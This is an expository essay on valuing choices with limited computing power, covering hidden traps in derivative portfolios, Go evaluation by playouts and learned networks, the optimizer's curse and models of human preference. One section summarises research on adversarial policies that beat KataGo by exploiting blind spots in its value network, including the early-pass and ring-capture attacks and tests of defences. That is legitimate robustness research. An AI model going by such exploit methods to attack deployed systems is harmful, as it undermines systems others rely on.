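All this depends on the densest subgraph assumption, a conjecture that, for portfolios with certain proportions, no efficient algorithm can reliably do better than chance at telling a random portfolio from one with a hidden trap. Computer scientists measure an algorithm's success by its advantage, the difference between how often it reports "tampered" for tampered portfolios and for honest ones. If every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage, the two kinds of portfolio are computationally indistinguishable.

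This means no test the agent can feasibly run provides useful evidence. Suppose a test reports "tampered" for 50% of honest portfolios and 50.1% of tampered ones, an advantage of 0.001. A report of "tampered" then has a likelihood ratio of 50.1 : 50, or about 1.002. An agent that started with even odds would raise the probability it assigns to tampering from 50% to 50.05%.

A test could still have a rare result that settles the question, such as one that never occurs for honest portfolios but occurs for one tampered portfolio in a thousand. But the agent can't count on seeing it. If the agent starts from even odds, a test with two possible results changes the agent's probability by at most half the test's advantage on average.

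The agent also can't build up weak evidence by repeating the test. Running a thousand tests and combining the results is itself an efficient test, so the assumption covers it too and implies that the small differences don't accumulate to anything useful. With the Miller–Rabin test, by contrast, ten passes turned a ratio of 4 into one of about a million. A thousand independent results of 1.002 would multiply to a ratio of more than 7, but the assumption rules this out. Under the assumption, further computation is worth close to nothing, and its value is negative once the resources it uses are subtracted, even though perfect computation would be worth a great deal.

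A clean result gives the agent little reason to trust the bank, because a tampered portfolio would have produced one almost as often. The agent must therefore rely on its prior. Since the bank profits from tampering and is unlikely to be caught, Arora and colleagues conclude that a buyer with limited computing power should assume the portfolio has been tampered with and pay only what it would then be worth.

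This hurts honest banks as well. In one of the paper's worked cases, a bank needs cash and values a dollar of assets at only 90 cents. Selling everything at a fair price would gain it 9% of the portfolio's lemon-free value. Because buyers don't know how many lemons it has, it loses 6.2 of those 9 percentage points if it sells the loans directly. If it sells derivatives instead, it loses 2.3 points when buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5 when they don't, which leaves it barely better off than if it had sold nothing. These losses depend on values chosen for illustration.

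An honest bank would like to prove that its portfolio contains no trap, as a seller of primes can prove that a number is prime. In their shorter account of the model, Arora and colleagues explain that computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove that a graph lacks a dense subgraph. Even if the bank handed over its full list of derivatives, the buyer would be no better informed.

### Objections and possible remedies

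Mike Trick objected that computers can often solve NP-hard problems, since NP-hardness describes only the worst cases. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* relays his objection but notes that the paper doesn't rely on worst-case difficulty. The paper's assumption is about randomly generated portfolios, which makes it relevant to buyers. It is also harder to justify, because it could be false even if every NP-hard problem is difficult in the worst case.

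Another answer could be to design derivatives that are harder to rig. A threshold on the number of defaults is easy to manipulate because that number normally varies by only about √D. In a derivative of 10,000 loans, the bank needs to place only a few hundred lemons to change the result. Arora and colleagues propose payment rules that would require many more lemons, which would make the hidden subgraph dense enough for known algorithms to find. They left the construction to a future paper and claimed only that it works in their simplified model. Among the designs they analyse in detail, those with gradual losses already remove much of the danger.

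A trusted public authority could also supply the random choices that assign loans to derivatives. Much like a freshly drawn base, this would protect the buyer by taking the important choice away from the seller. But banks often have to satisfy other constraints when they put together derivatives, so they may not be free to follow a random draw.

A contract could instead impose a large fine if anyone later finds a trap. Waiting for the losses helps in the basic model, because classes in which every loan defaulted are obviously lemons. It helps less if good classes and lemons have overlapping default rates. Suppose the rate is anywhere from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemons. Half the good classes then look like lemons even after the losses are known, and the trap may stay hidden. A fine could also fall on an honest bank whose portfolio contained a dense subgraph by accident.

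The model does not show that hidden traps caused the financial crisis of 2007–09. Arora and colleagues accept that the usual explanation, faulty pricing models, is probably correct. Rating agencies were using simple simulations that didn't look for traps. Real banks also don't assign loans at random, and the paper's results apply as portfolios grow very large, so they can't establish how hard it is to check a particular portfolio of ordinary size.

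The assumption remains unproved, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Arora and colleagues support it by reviewing the known methods, which include counting shared classes, counting small loops in the graph, and semidefinite programming, which is more powerful. They chose proportions at which none of these methods works. A related assumption underlies a proposed encryption system, but that system uses different proportions and needs a second assumption, so its security wouldn't settle whether this assumption holds. Any better algorithm would reduce the losses in the table. A buyer who treats every feasible test as worthless is therefore relying on the failure of known algorithms, much as a user of Baillie–PSW relies on the failure of known ways to build a composite that passes.

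## Valuing a position in Go by sampled play

An option can be hard to value even when no information is hidden. In the board game Go, as in chess, the rules determine the result of every position if neither side makes a mistake. But on a full-sized board, computers can work out that result only when the game is nearly over.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under area scoring, each player counts their own stones plus the empty points in regions that only their stones border. White also gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. If the komi includes half a point, there are no draws.

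### The value that the rules fix

Suppose an agent playing Black values a win at 1 and a loss at 0. It can value a finished game by counting. Working backwards from finished games gives the value of every other position. If it is Black's turn, the position is worth as much as the best position Black can move to. If it is White's turn, the position is worth as much as the one White can move to that is worst for Black. The result is the position's value under perfect play.

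In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) compute such values for small boards, measured as the number of points by which Black wins. To show that an empty 4×7 board is worth 12 points, their program proves that Black can win with a komi of 11.5 and that White can win with a komi of 12.5. It solved the 5×5 board in 16 minutes on six processor threads, and the largest boards it has solved have 30 intersections. A full-size board has 361 intersections and about 2 × 10^170 legal positions.

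These values depend on the exact rules. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board. Black wins the 4×7 board by 12 points under this rule, but takes all 28 under the simpler repetition rule that most earlier solutions used. Under superko, two identical boards can have different values, because a capture that is legal in one game may repeat an earlier board in the other. So the agent has to value a board together with its history.

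### Random playouts

A random playout tests the position with much less computation. Starting from the position, a program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends and records the winner. It repeats this many times and uses the share of playouts that Black wins as its estimate of the position's value.

*Learning to Play* (2026) traces the idea to Abramson's 1990 experiments with the game Othello and to an early Go program by Brügmann. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried it again in 2003. These programs had no built-in knowledge of what makes a position good, and they played Go weakly but better than random.

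If Black wins a fraction p of all random playouts, an estimate of p from N playouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), so running 100 times as many playouts makes the standard error ten times smaller. When p is 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 for 100 playouts and 0.005 for 10,000. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of p, so an estimate is usually within 10 percentage points of p after 100 playouts and within 1 after 10,000.

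Suppose Black wins 52% of random playouts after one move and 50% after another. With 100 playouts of each, the first move has the higher sampled win rate only about 61% of the time, but this rises to 99.8% with 10,000 playouts of each.

### More playouts of the wrong game

For the tiled floor, sampling error was the only problem, because the agent cared about the share of white tiles and sampled exactly that. In Go, the agent cares about the result against a good opponent, but playouts sample the results of random play. The difference is a bias that extra playouts don't reduce.

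A tiny game shows how serious this can be. Black can choose move A or move B.

| | After move A | After move B |
|---|---|---|
| White's turn | Four replies: one wins for White, three win for Black | Two replies, neither of which ends the game |
| Black's next turn | None, because the game is over | One winning move and one losing move, whichever reply White chose |
| Share of random playouts that Black wins | 75% | 50% |
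| Winner under perfect play | White | Black |

Black should choose B, but random playouts favour A because a random White player usually misses the one winning reply to A. More playouts therefore make the agent's decision worse. With one playout of each move, and a coin toss to break ties, it chooses B 37.5% of the time, but with 100 playouts of each, it chooses B less than once in 10,000 tries.

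The agent knows how often random players win from a position, but not how strong that is as evidence of who wins under perfect play. It could learn this from solved positions. Suppose Black wins more than half the playouts in 80% of the positions won for Black and in 30% of those lost for Black. A win rate above one half then has a likelihood ratio of 8:3, which raises even odds to a probability of about 73%. More playouts can make the agent certain that the rate is above one half, but that result still has a likelihood ratio of only 8:3. Unlike another Miller–Rabin test with a fresh base, another playout has no guaranteed minimum likelihood ratio.

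### Search and learned estimates

In 2006, programmers combined playouts with a search tree, a record of the positions the program has reached so far. Two of the first programs to use this method, Monte Carlo tree search, were Sylvain Gelly's MoGo and Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone. *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015) explains that the program counts how many trials have passed through each position in the tree and how many of those ended in a win. A common rule for choosing the next move to try adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / m) to each move's win rate, where n is the number of trials from the position and m is the number that used that move. The program therefore concentrates on moves that have worked well for the player whose turn it is, but sometimes returns to neglected ones.

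In the tiny game, this corrects the ranking. White's winning reply to A does well in the first few trials, so the program tries it more often. Once nine in ten trials after A use that reply, Black's win rate there falls to 10%. After B, the program learns to choose Black's winning moves, and once it does so in nine trials out of ten, Black's win rate rises to 90%.

On a full-size board, the tree can cover only a small part of the game, so the program still has to estimate the value of positions at the tree's edge. Programmers soon found that their programs played better when the playouts favoured sensible moves over random ones.

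Later programs learned to estimate those values. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network with two main outputs. One suggests moves and the other, the value head, estimates the chance of winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo trains by playing against itself. The value head learns to predict who wins those games, and the other output learns to match the moves the search chooses. This greatly reduces the bias, since KataGo's play is much closer to perfect than random play. But the value head still estimates how often KataGo would beat itself, which can differ from the value under perfect play.

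### Where the exact values come from

In the discussion of Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, one commenter argued that people constantly pursue goals they can't evaluate. A general can't calculate the probability of winning a war, but he can tell that some actions make winning more likely. Another commenter replied that programs like AlphaGo, a neural-network Go program, learn such shortcuts from feedback, and that someone must be able to compute the utility at some point to give that feedback.

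Go meets this requirement because anyone can score a finished game. Without those scores, a network could train only by making its estimate for each position agree with its estimates for the positions that follow. Estimating a 50% chance of winning for every position would achieve perfect agreement without distinguishing good positions from bad ones.

The feedback doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a referee misreports one result in ten at random. A position that Black wins a fraction p of the time will have a reported win rate of 0.1 + 0.8p. The reported rates still rank positions in the right order, so an agent that only needs to choose the best move can ignore the errors. If it needs the actual probabilities, it can reverse the formula, but only if it knows the error rate. Finding that rate, or checking that the errors don't favour certain kinds of position, requires comparing some of the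 reports with true scores. So the commenter who asked for an exact evaluation somewhere seems to be nearly right. A learner can manage with answers that are right on average, as Kosoy's result about practice questions also implies, but it needs some reason to believe that they are.

Finished games don't fully meet even this weaker requirement. The score is exact for the final board, but for a position 100 moves earlier it shows only what happened when two particular players continued from there. If both tend to make the same mistake, the results will differ on average from those of perfect play, and a network that predicts them accurately will have the same bias.

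Exact values under perfect play, which are available for small boards, can also be used to train an estimate. Kharma and Schintke fitted a simple statistical model to positions whose winners their program had already proved. The model uses 14 features, such as the number of stones and the number of groups in danger of capture. They tested it on each board after fitting it to the others. On average, it gave the true winner a probability of about 88%, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored the position. (These are geometric means calculated from the reported log losses of 0.13 and 0.70.) Their program uses the estimates only to decide what to examine first, so a bad estimate can waste time without changing a result.

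A solver can also check estimates that a program learned by other means. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) does this for Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. On a 7×7 board, which has about 10^22 positions, a solver finds the exact value of most positions in under a minute. No solver can do this for the middle of a full-sized game of Go.

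### The best-looking move of ten

Even unbiased estimates become misleading when an agent uses them to choose. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest one is likely to be highest partly because of an upward error, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than estimated.

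Suppose Black has ten moves and would win exactly 50% of playouts after each. The agent runs 100 playouts per move, so each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent estimates with normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the best-looking move will show a win rate of about 57.7%. With 10,000 playouts per move, it will show about 50.8%. The error also grows with the number of options. It averages 0.85 standard errors for three equal options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports an average of about 2 for thirty. For the 361 possible first moves on a full-size board, it would be about 2.9. With 100 playouts per move, that is enough to make a move with a true win rate of 50% appear to win about 65% of the time.

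The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard error apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 standard errors on average. When they are three standard errors apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.07 on average. The original paper had understated the overrating because of a simulation error, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one standard error.

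Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the true values are normally distributed around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the estimate x has a standard error of σ, the corrected value is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the moves' true win rates have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. After 100 playouts, the standard error of an estimate is also about 5 points, so the agent should halve the estimate's distance from 50%. A move that won 60% of its 100 playouts therefore has a corrected value of 55%. If another move won 57% of 10,000 playouts, its standard error is only 0.5 points and its corrected value is 56.9%. The agent should choose the second move, although the first has the higher raw estimate. If all the estimates had the same standard error and the same prior, the correction would lower the agent's expectations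 without changing its choice.

The agent needs to know both how accurate its estimates are and how much the true values vary. With playouts, accuracy is easy to calculate, but the variation in true values is harder to estimate, and getting it wrong can leave some of the curse uncorrected. If the agent assumes the true values have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points when all ten moves are equal, it lowers its estimate for the best-looking move from 57.7% to 53.9%, which is still too high.

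It can estimate the variation from the options themselves. If ten moves are equal, their estimates after 100 playouts will differ by about as much as sampling error alone would make them, which suggests that the moves hardly differ. This is a form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler used it, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's comment on their paper. Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a related method removed more of the bias than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

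The agent with the heaps didn't need a separate correction because its odds already included the prior. If the prior and likelihoods are right, it can choose the heap with the highest posterior expected utility out of the ten and not expect to be disappointed.

None of this corrects the ranking in the tiny game. After 10,000 playouts, move A's win rate of 75% has a standard error of less than half a percentage point, so the formula barely changes it, even though the win rate is the wrong quantity to estimate. Choosing the highest estimate also favours options that the method systematically overrates, and the formula does not correct for this.

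### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

An opponent can look for such errors deliberately. Wang and colleagues trained programs called adversaries to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched more. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

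The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against this repaired version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It isn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs can beat it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it is losing to this adversary. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo's estimate can stay high for many moves after its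 position is irreversibly lost.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training a new adversary to beat KataGo. For the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They then trained or retrained an adversary against each defended program. The table includes results from both papers. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move.

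| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
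| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching more helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Unlike repeating a primality test with fresh bases, searching more uses the same network to evaluate every position, so if the network misjudges rings, its errors will probably point in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

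The defences did work against attacks the programs had already met. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time when it searched 256 positions per move. But it didn't learn to handle rings in general. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing, won 81% of its games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo 91% of the time at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where superko would stop KataGo from recapturing, even though the network's inputs show which moves superko forbids.

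People can exploit these weaknesses too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have reproduced the attack against several Go programs. Tseng and colleagues report that an expert could also copy the attacks on the versions with ring training and on the vision transformer.

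Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, though they don't rule out that another design would help. A program that only plays copies of itself may rarely see the positions where its estimates are worst. Its estimate of 99% can then be accurate for the games it trained on but almost uninformative for a position that an adversary has steered it into, just as passing a primality test with a fixed base is no evidence that a number isn't a composite built to pass with that base. In Go, the developer can at least see the mistake from the final score and add the position to the next round of training. KataGo's developer did this in early 2024 with positions from two of the new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version.

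## How people estimate what they want

A Go program evaluates one position at a time, but people often make many choices together, and the value of one can depend on the others. A shopper may know exactly how much she would enjoy any basket of groceries and still be unable to find the best one, because there are too many to compare.

Suppose she wants some fruit next week. She has to choose one of two farms for each kind of fruit, and each farm delivers only in certain weather. Sun, rain, snow and fog are equally likely. She can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so the week is worth 1 if any fruit arrives and 0 if none does.

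| Fruit | First farm delivers in | Second farm delivers in |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | Sun or fog | Rain |
| Bananas | Sun | Snow |
| Cherries | Rain | Snow or fog |

If she considers each fruit separately, she will buy apples from the first farm and cherries from the second, because each then has a 50% chance of arriving instead of 25%. But nothing will arrive if it rains, whichever farm she picks for bananas, so her chance of getting fruit is 75%. If she instead buys cherries from the first farm too, where they are less reliable, and bananas from the second, she will get fruit in any weather.

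She can find this order by checking all eight possibilities, but with 100 kinds of fruit there would be 2^100, or about 10^30. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, uses a similar shopper to show that no efficient method can always find the best order unless P equals NP. Each kind of weather sets a condition with two parts. In sun, for example, fruit arrives if the apples or the bananas come from the first farm. Satisfying as many of these conditions as possible is a standard NP-hard problem, like finding Lingamneni's Dutch books.

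### When efficient choice is possible

Camara's decision-maker makes n choices, such as how much to buy of each of n goods, and the results may be uncertain. Her choices are "rational" if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. They are "tractable" if an efficient algorithm can make them from a description of the menu. Both conditions must hold for every menu she might face.

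Camara starts with goods that are interchangeable, as money from different investments is. If P is not equal to NP, choices about such goods can be both rational and tractable only if the utility function is additively separable:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

With a function like this, she can make each choice separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. For 100 choices between two options, she has to evaluate 200 options instead of 2^100 combinations. The fruit shopper's utility function doesn't have this form, because a second fruit adds nothing once one has arrived.

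The condition is severe. An investor who cares only about her total income meets it only if she values every extra pound equally. An investor who would rather have £50 for certain than an even chance of £100 or nothing doesn't value money this way, so she can't always find her best portfolio efficiently.

More utility functions qualify when the goods aren't interchangeable. In another of Camara's examples, someone chooses a place to live, some sunscreen and a winter coat. The value of the sunscreen and the coat depends on the place, but neither affects the value of the other, so she can find the best sunscreen and the best coat for each place and then compare the places. With ten cities and 20 products in five versions each, this takes about 1,000 evaluations, compared with nearly 10^15 for checking every combination. Camara calls the method dynamic choice bracketing.

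The general condition concerns a graph with a dot for each choice and a line between any two choices whose values can't be separated. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting dots and merging dots that share a line. Efficient rational choice requires this number to grow no faster than the logarithm of n. It stays tiny in the city example because every line leads to the city. In the fruit example, it equals the number of fruits because every dot is joined to every other. The proof that the condition is necessary relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The proof that it is sufficient covers menus with a separate list of options for each choice, but not, for example, menus with a shared budget.

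NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, as Mike Trick pointed out about rigged derivatives. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara responds by considering an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. A person could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse if it hasn't finished. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. The answer is fair, but it means that the theorems don't limit how well people can do on typical menus. They also don't restrict choices from any single menu, just as Kosoy's definition doesn't restrict the estimate for any single number.

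Another objection is that people aren't Turing machines. Camara replies that the results assume only that people can't efficiently solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard. If the shopper could always make her best choice quickly, others could use her orders to solve those problems.

### Breaking the axioms to do better

Anyone whose preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Camara shows that a bounded agent may do better by violating these axioms.

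Suppose someone will draw one ball from an urn that holds two red balls and 100 balls numbered 1 to 100. For each number, an investor chooses either a numbered ticket, which pays £1 if that number comes up, or a red ticket, which pays £1 if either red ball comes up. Her utility is the square root of her total winnings in pounds.

A red ticket pays twice as often as a numbered one, so an investor who makes each choice separately takes 100 red tickets. She wins £100 with probability 2/102, for an expected utility of 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20. With 100 numbered tickets she would almost certainly win £1, for an expected utility of 0.98. With 10,000 choices, choosing separately gives her about a fiftieth of the expected utility she could have had.

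Camara proves that, for many utility functions including this one, every efficient chooser who obeys the axioms can fail in the same way. To obey them efficiently, she has to act on a utility function with few interactions, so she makes a large group of choices separately from one another. As the number of choices grows, the share of the best payoff that she can guarantee falls to zero.

A "greedy" investor does much better. She goes through the choices in order and takes whichever ticket adds more to her expected utility, given the tickets she already holds. She begins with a red ticket. A second red ticket would add about 0.008, because it pays only when the first one does, but a numbered ticket adds about 0.010. So she takes numbered tickets from then on and ends with an expected utility of 101/102, the highest possible.

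The greedy method won't always find the best choice. If apples could arrive in either sun or rain but bananas only in sun, a greedy shopper might choose the apples that arrive in sun and get fruit in only one kind of weather instead of two. That is half the best payoff, and Camara proves that the method never does worse than half if having more is never worse and each addition is worth less the more she already has.

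There is no continuous utility function that the greedy investor always maximises, so an observer who tried to infer one from her choices would call her irrational. The observer would be wrong about her values, which are definite. Inconsistent choices are therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't know what she wants, since she may only be trying to compute less.

### Valuing a sandwich without valuing the world

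If utility is a function of whole worlds, even someone deciding whether to buy a sandwich has to value the entire world in which she buys it and the entire world in which she doesn't. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects this view of utility.

The usual way to build a utility function is to give two reference prospects the values 0 and 1, then rate every other prospect by finding a gamble between those two that is equally good. For someone buying a sandwich, the reference prospects might be worlds that differ from her own in how many third cousins she has, who won an election in Siberia, or whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. To rate the sandwich precisely enough, she would need to decide how much she cares about each of these differences. Yet people buy lunch without doing this. Even a perfectly rational person might therefore have no use for her utility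 function when making decisions.

The natural reply is that weighing the price against the taste is itself an approximate calculation of expected utility. The buyer can ignore everything the sandwich won't change and choose a convenient unit, such as a pound or a year of healthy life. The unit only needs to be more stable than the thing it measures, and a pound is stable enough for deciding whether to buy a sandwich. That holds even though, as a defender of the original argument could object, such units aren't fixed either. After more thought, someone might change her mind about how living to 51 instead of 50 compares with living to 1,001 instead of 1,000.

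Camara's condition explains when the reply works. If the value of a world is the value of the sandwich plus the value of everything else, then the value of everything else is the same whether or not she buys the sandwich, and it cancels. A sandwich that brings 5 units of enjoyment and costs 3 is worth buying whether the rest of the world is worth a thousand or minus a thousand. But if she is going out to dinner in an hour, the sandwich may spoil the meal, so the value of the dinner no longer cancels. She needs to know what the sandwich interacts with, but that is far less than she would need to know to value the whole world.

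### Where a person's values come from

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher Pollock reaches a similar condition by asking how a mind could store its values. Suppose 150 features of life matter to someone, and each can be present or absent. A ranking of every combination would have 2^150 entries, or more than 10^45. (Pollock counts situations more generously and gets 2^300.) If she instead stores a number for each feature, she needs only 150 entries and can value a combination by adding the numbers for its features. A ranking of the features wouldn't let her do this, because she can't work out where tea with cake belongs from knowing only that tea ranks third and cake fifth.

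Some features interact, and these need their own entries. In Pollock's example, a dish of vanilla ice cream is worth less right after a dill pickle. He also gives a rule for combinations that overlap. If coffee is worth 2, coffee with milk 3, and coffee with cake 6, then coffee with both is worth 3 + 6 − 2 = 7. Subtracting 2 avoids counting the coffee twice. The scheme saves space only if such exceptions are rare, much as Camara's shopper can choose efficiently only if few of her choices interact.

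The stored numbers can't all be present from birth, because a person can't value democracy, for example, before she has learned what it is. Pollock traces them to a feeling he calls situation-liking, which is roughly how satisfied someone feels with how things are going. Hunger, pain and tiredness affect this feeling from the start, and other things come to affect it through conditioning.

Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she does, she finds the flights boring, hates the food, and is frightened to be surrounded by strangers whose language she doesn't speak. She may still say for years that she likes foreign travel. Pollock thinks she is mistaken, because travelling doesn't make her like her situation. On his account, the value of a feature is the change in situation-liking that it can be expected to cause, added up over time. A ten-hour flight at −2 an hour followed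 by 50 hours of sightseeing at +1 an hour would total 30.

Liking a situation isn't always a reliable guide to its value. Pollock borrows Robert Nozick's example of an experience machine, which could convince a physicist that he had found a unified theory when he hadn't. The physicist would be content, but he wanted to find the theory, not just to believe he had. Pollock therefore takes a situation's value to be how much the person would like it if they knew the relevant facts.

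Pollock suggests that people evaluate something new by imagining it, noticing how much they like what they imagine, and using that feeling as an estimate. Someone thinking about a sandwich imagines being hungry, walking to the kitchen, making the sandwich and eating it, and pays attention only to the parts that would change how she feels. She doesn't need numbers, just as people can sketch a shape with roughly the average area of three irregular shapes without measuring them. Pollock bases this account on what a mind could feasibly store and compute, and doesn't test it by experiment.

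### How much a reaction reveals

A person's imagined reaction to something can serve as a probabilistic test of whether she would enjoy it. The test's likelihood ratio is how often she has that reaction to things she would enjoy, divided by how often she has it to things she wouldn't.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend a year abroad. The year is worth 10 to her if she enjoys it and −15 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two equally likely, so its expected utility is −2.5. She imagines the year and feels pleased. She recalls that eight of the last ten experiences she enjoyed had seemed pleasant in advance, as had five of the last ten she disliked. Her reaction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8:5. This raises the probability that she will enjoy the year to about 62% and its expected utility to about 0.4, barely enough to favor going.

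She could imagine the year again, but she would probably leave out the same things. If she forgot the loneliness the first time, a second daydream is about equally likely to be pleasant whether or not she would enjoy living there, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 : 1. If she counted five such daydreams as independent tests, she would put the probability at 91%, making the same mistake as someone who repeats a primality test with the same base. She could learn more by imagining a part of the year she hadn't considered, such as a wet Tuesday evening in February, or by visiting for a fortnight. If she enjoys 80% of visits to places where she would like to live and 20% of visits to places where she wouldn't, a good visit has a likelihood ratio of 4 : 1. If the visit and the daydream don't share errors, a good visit raises the probability to 86% and the expected utility to about 6.6.

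In the prime example, the likelihoods came from a theorem, but this woman has no formula for what she enjoys. She has to estimate the likelihoods from her own record, and 20 experiences give only a rough figure. The record can also be wrong, as it would have been for Pollock's traveller, who would have listed her trips among the things she enjoyed.

### Choosing by noisy impressions

Many psychologists think that people make even simple choices by combining a series of unreliable impressions. In a basic model, someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar gets a stream of impressions, each favouring one or the other. She chooses whichever is first to get four more impressions than the other.

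| Chance that an impression favours the better option | Chance of choosing the better option | Average number of impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the options are equally good) | – | 16 |
| 52% | 58% | 15.9 |
| 60% | 84% | 13.4 |
| 80% | 99.6% | 6.6 |

If she knew the chance was 60%, each impression would have a likelihood ratio of 3:2, and a lead of four would give odds of (3/2)^4, or about 5:1. The rule therefore amounts to testing until the odds reach a fixed level. It predicts that people will be slower and less consistent when two options are close in value. MacIver (2022), in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, similarly expects a choice between nearly equal options to be more or less a coin toss, because people measure their own preferences imprecisely. He thinks a sensible person shouldn't mind, since the choice then hardly matters. The model's chooser,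 however, thinks longest when the least is at stake. An agent that stopped at the best time, as described for the heaps, would give up on near-ties sooner.

Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel applied a model of this kind in 2010 to people choosing between two snack foods while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In their model, the food a person is looking at counts in full and the other counts for less. Suppose a woman values the chocolate at 5 and the apple at 4, and the food she isn't looking at counts for 30% of its value. While she looks at the chocolate, the balance moves towards it at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. While she looks at the apple, the balance moves towards the apple at a rate of 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. If she spends more than about 60% of the time looking at the apple, she will tend to choose it even though she likes it less.

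The model can explain why people tend to choose what they have looked at longer, but it doesn't predict where they will look or why. That matters here because an agent using its tests well would look wherever another impression was most likely to change its choice.

Psychologists have also used sampling to explain variation in people's judgements. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, describes a pattern called posterior matching. A Bayesian who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right should give that answer every time. But in many studies people's answers vary, and each answer comes up about as often as a Bayesian would expect it to be right. Someone would produce this pattern if she imagined a single possibility, drawn at random according to her beliefs, and gave the answer that fit it. She would be right 58% of the time instead of 70%, which could still be worthwhile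 if thinking longer takes a lot of time or effort.

Posterior matching in a group's answers is only weak evidence that individuals are sampling. The group's answers would look the same if 70% of people were certain of one answer, 30% were certain of the other, and nobody had sampled. Repeated answers from the same person are more informative, and Davis notes that these vary too.

Some mistakes may come from limited memory instead of noisy impressions. An abstract in the University of Cambridge's *Final Programme 2nd Workshop on Computational Complexity and Economic Decision Making* (2025) describes a model of how people choose among options with several attributes, based on how much working memory the choice requires. Someone comparing ten flats one at a time has to remember only the best so far and a running total for the current one. If she compares all their rents, then all their sizes,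 then all their locations, she has to keep ten running totals. A version of the model with one adjustable parameter closely matched the pattern of people's errors across six treatments in an existing experiment. If memory causes such errors, collecting more impressions of each flat won't remove them and might add to what she has to remember.

### Answers that depend on the question

All of this assumes that a person has a preference for the tests to reveal. Experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran in the early 1970s give a reason to doubt it. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Such a pair might be a 90% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £90, which are both worth £9 on average. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

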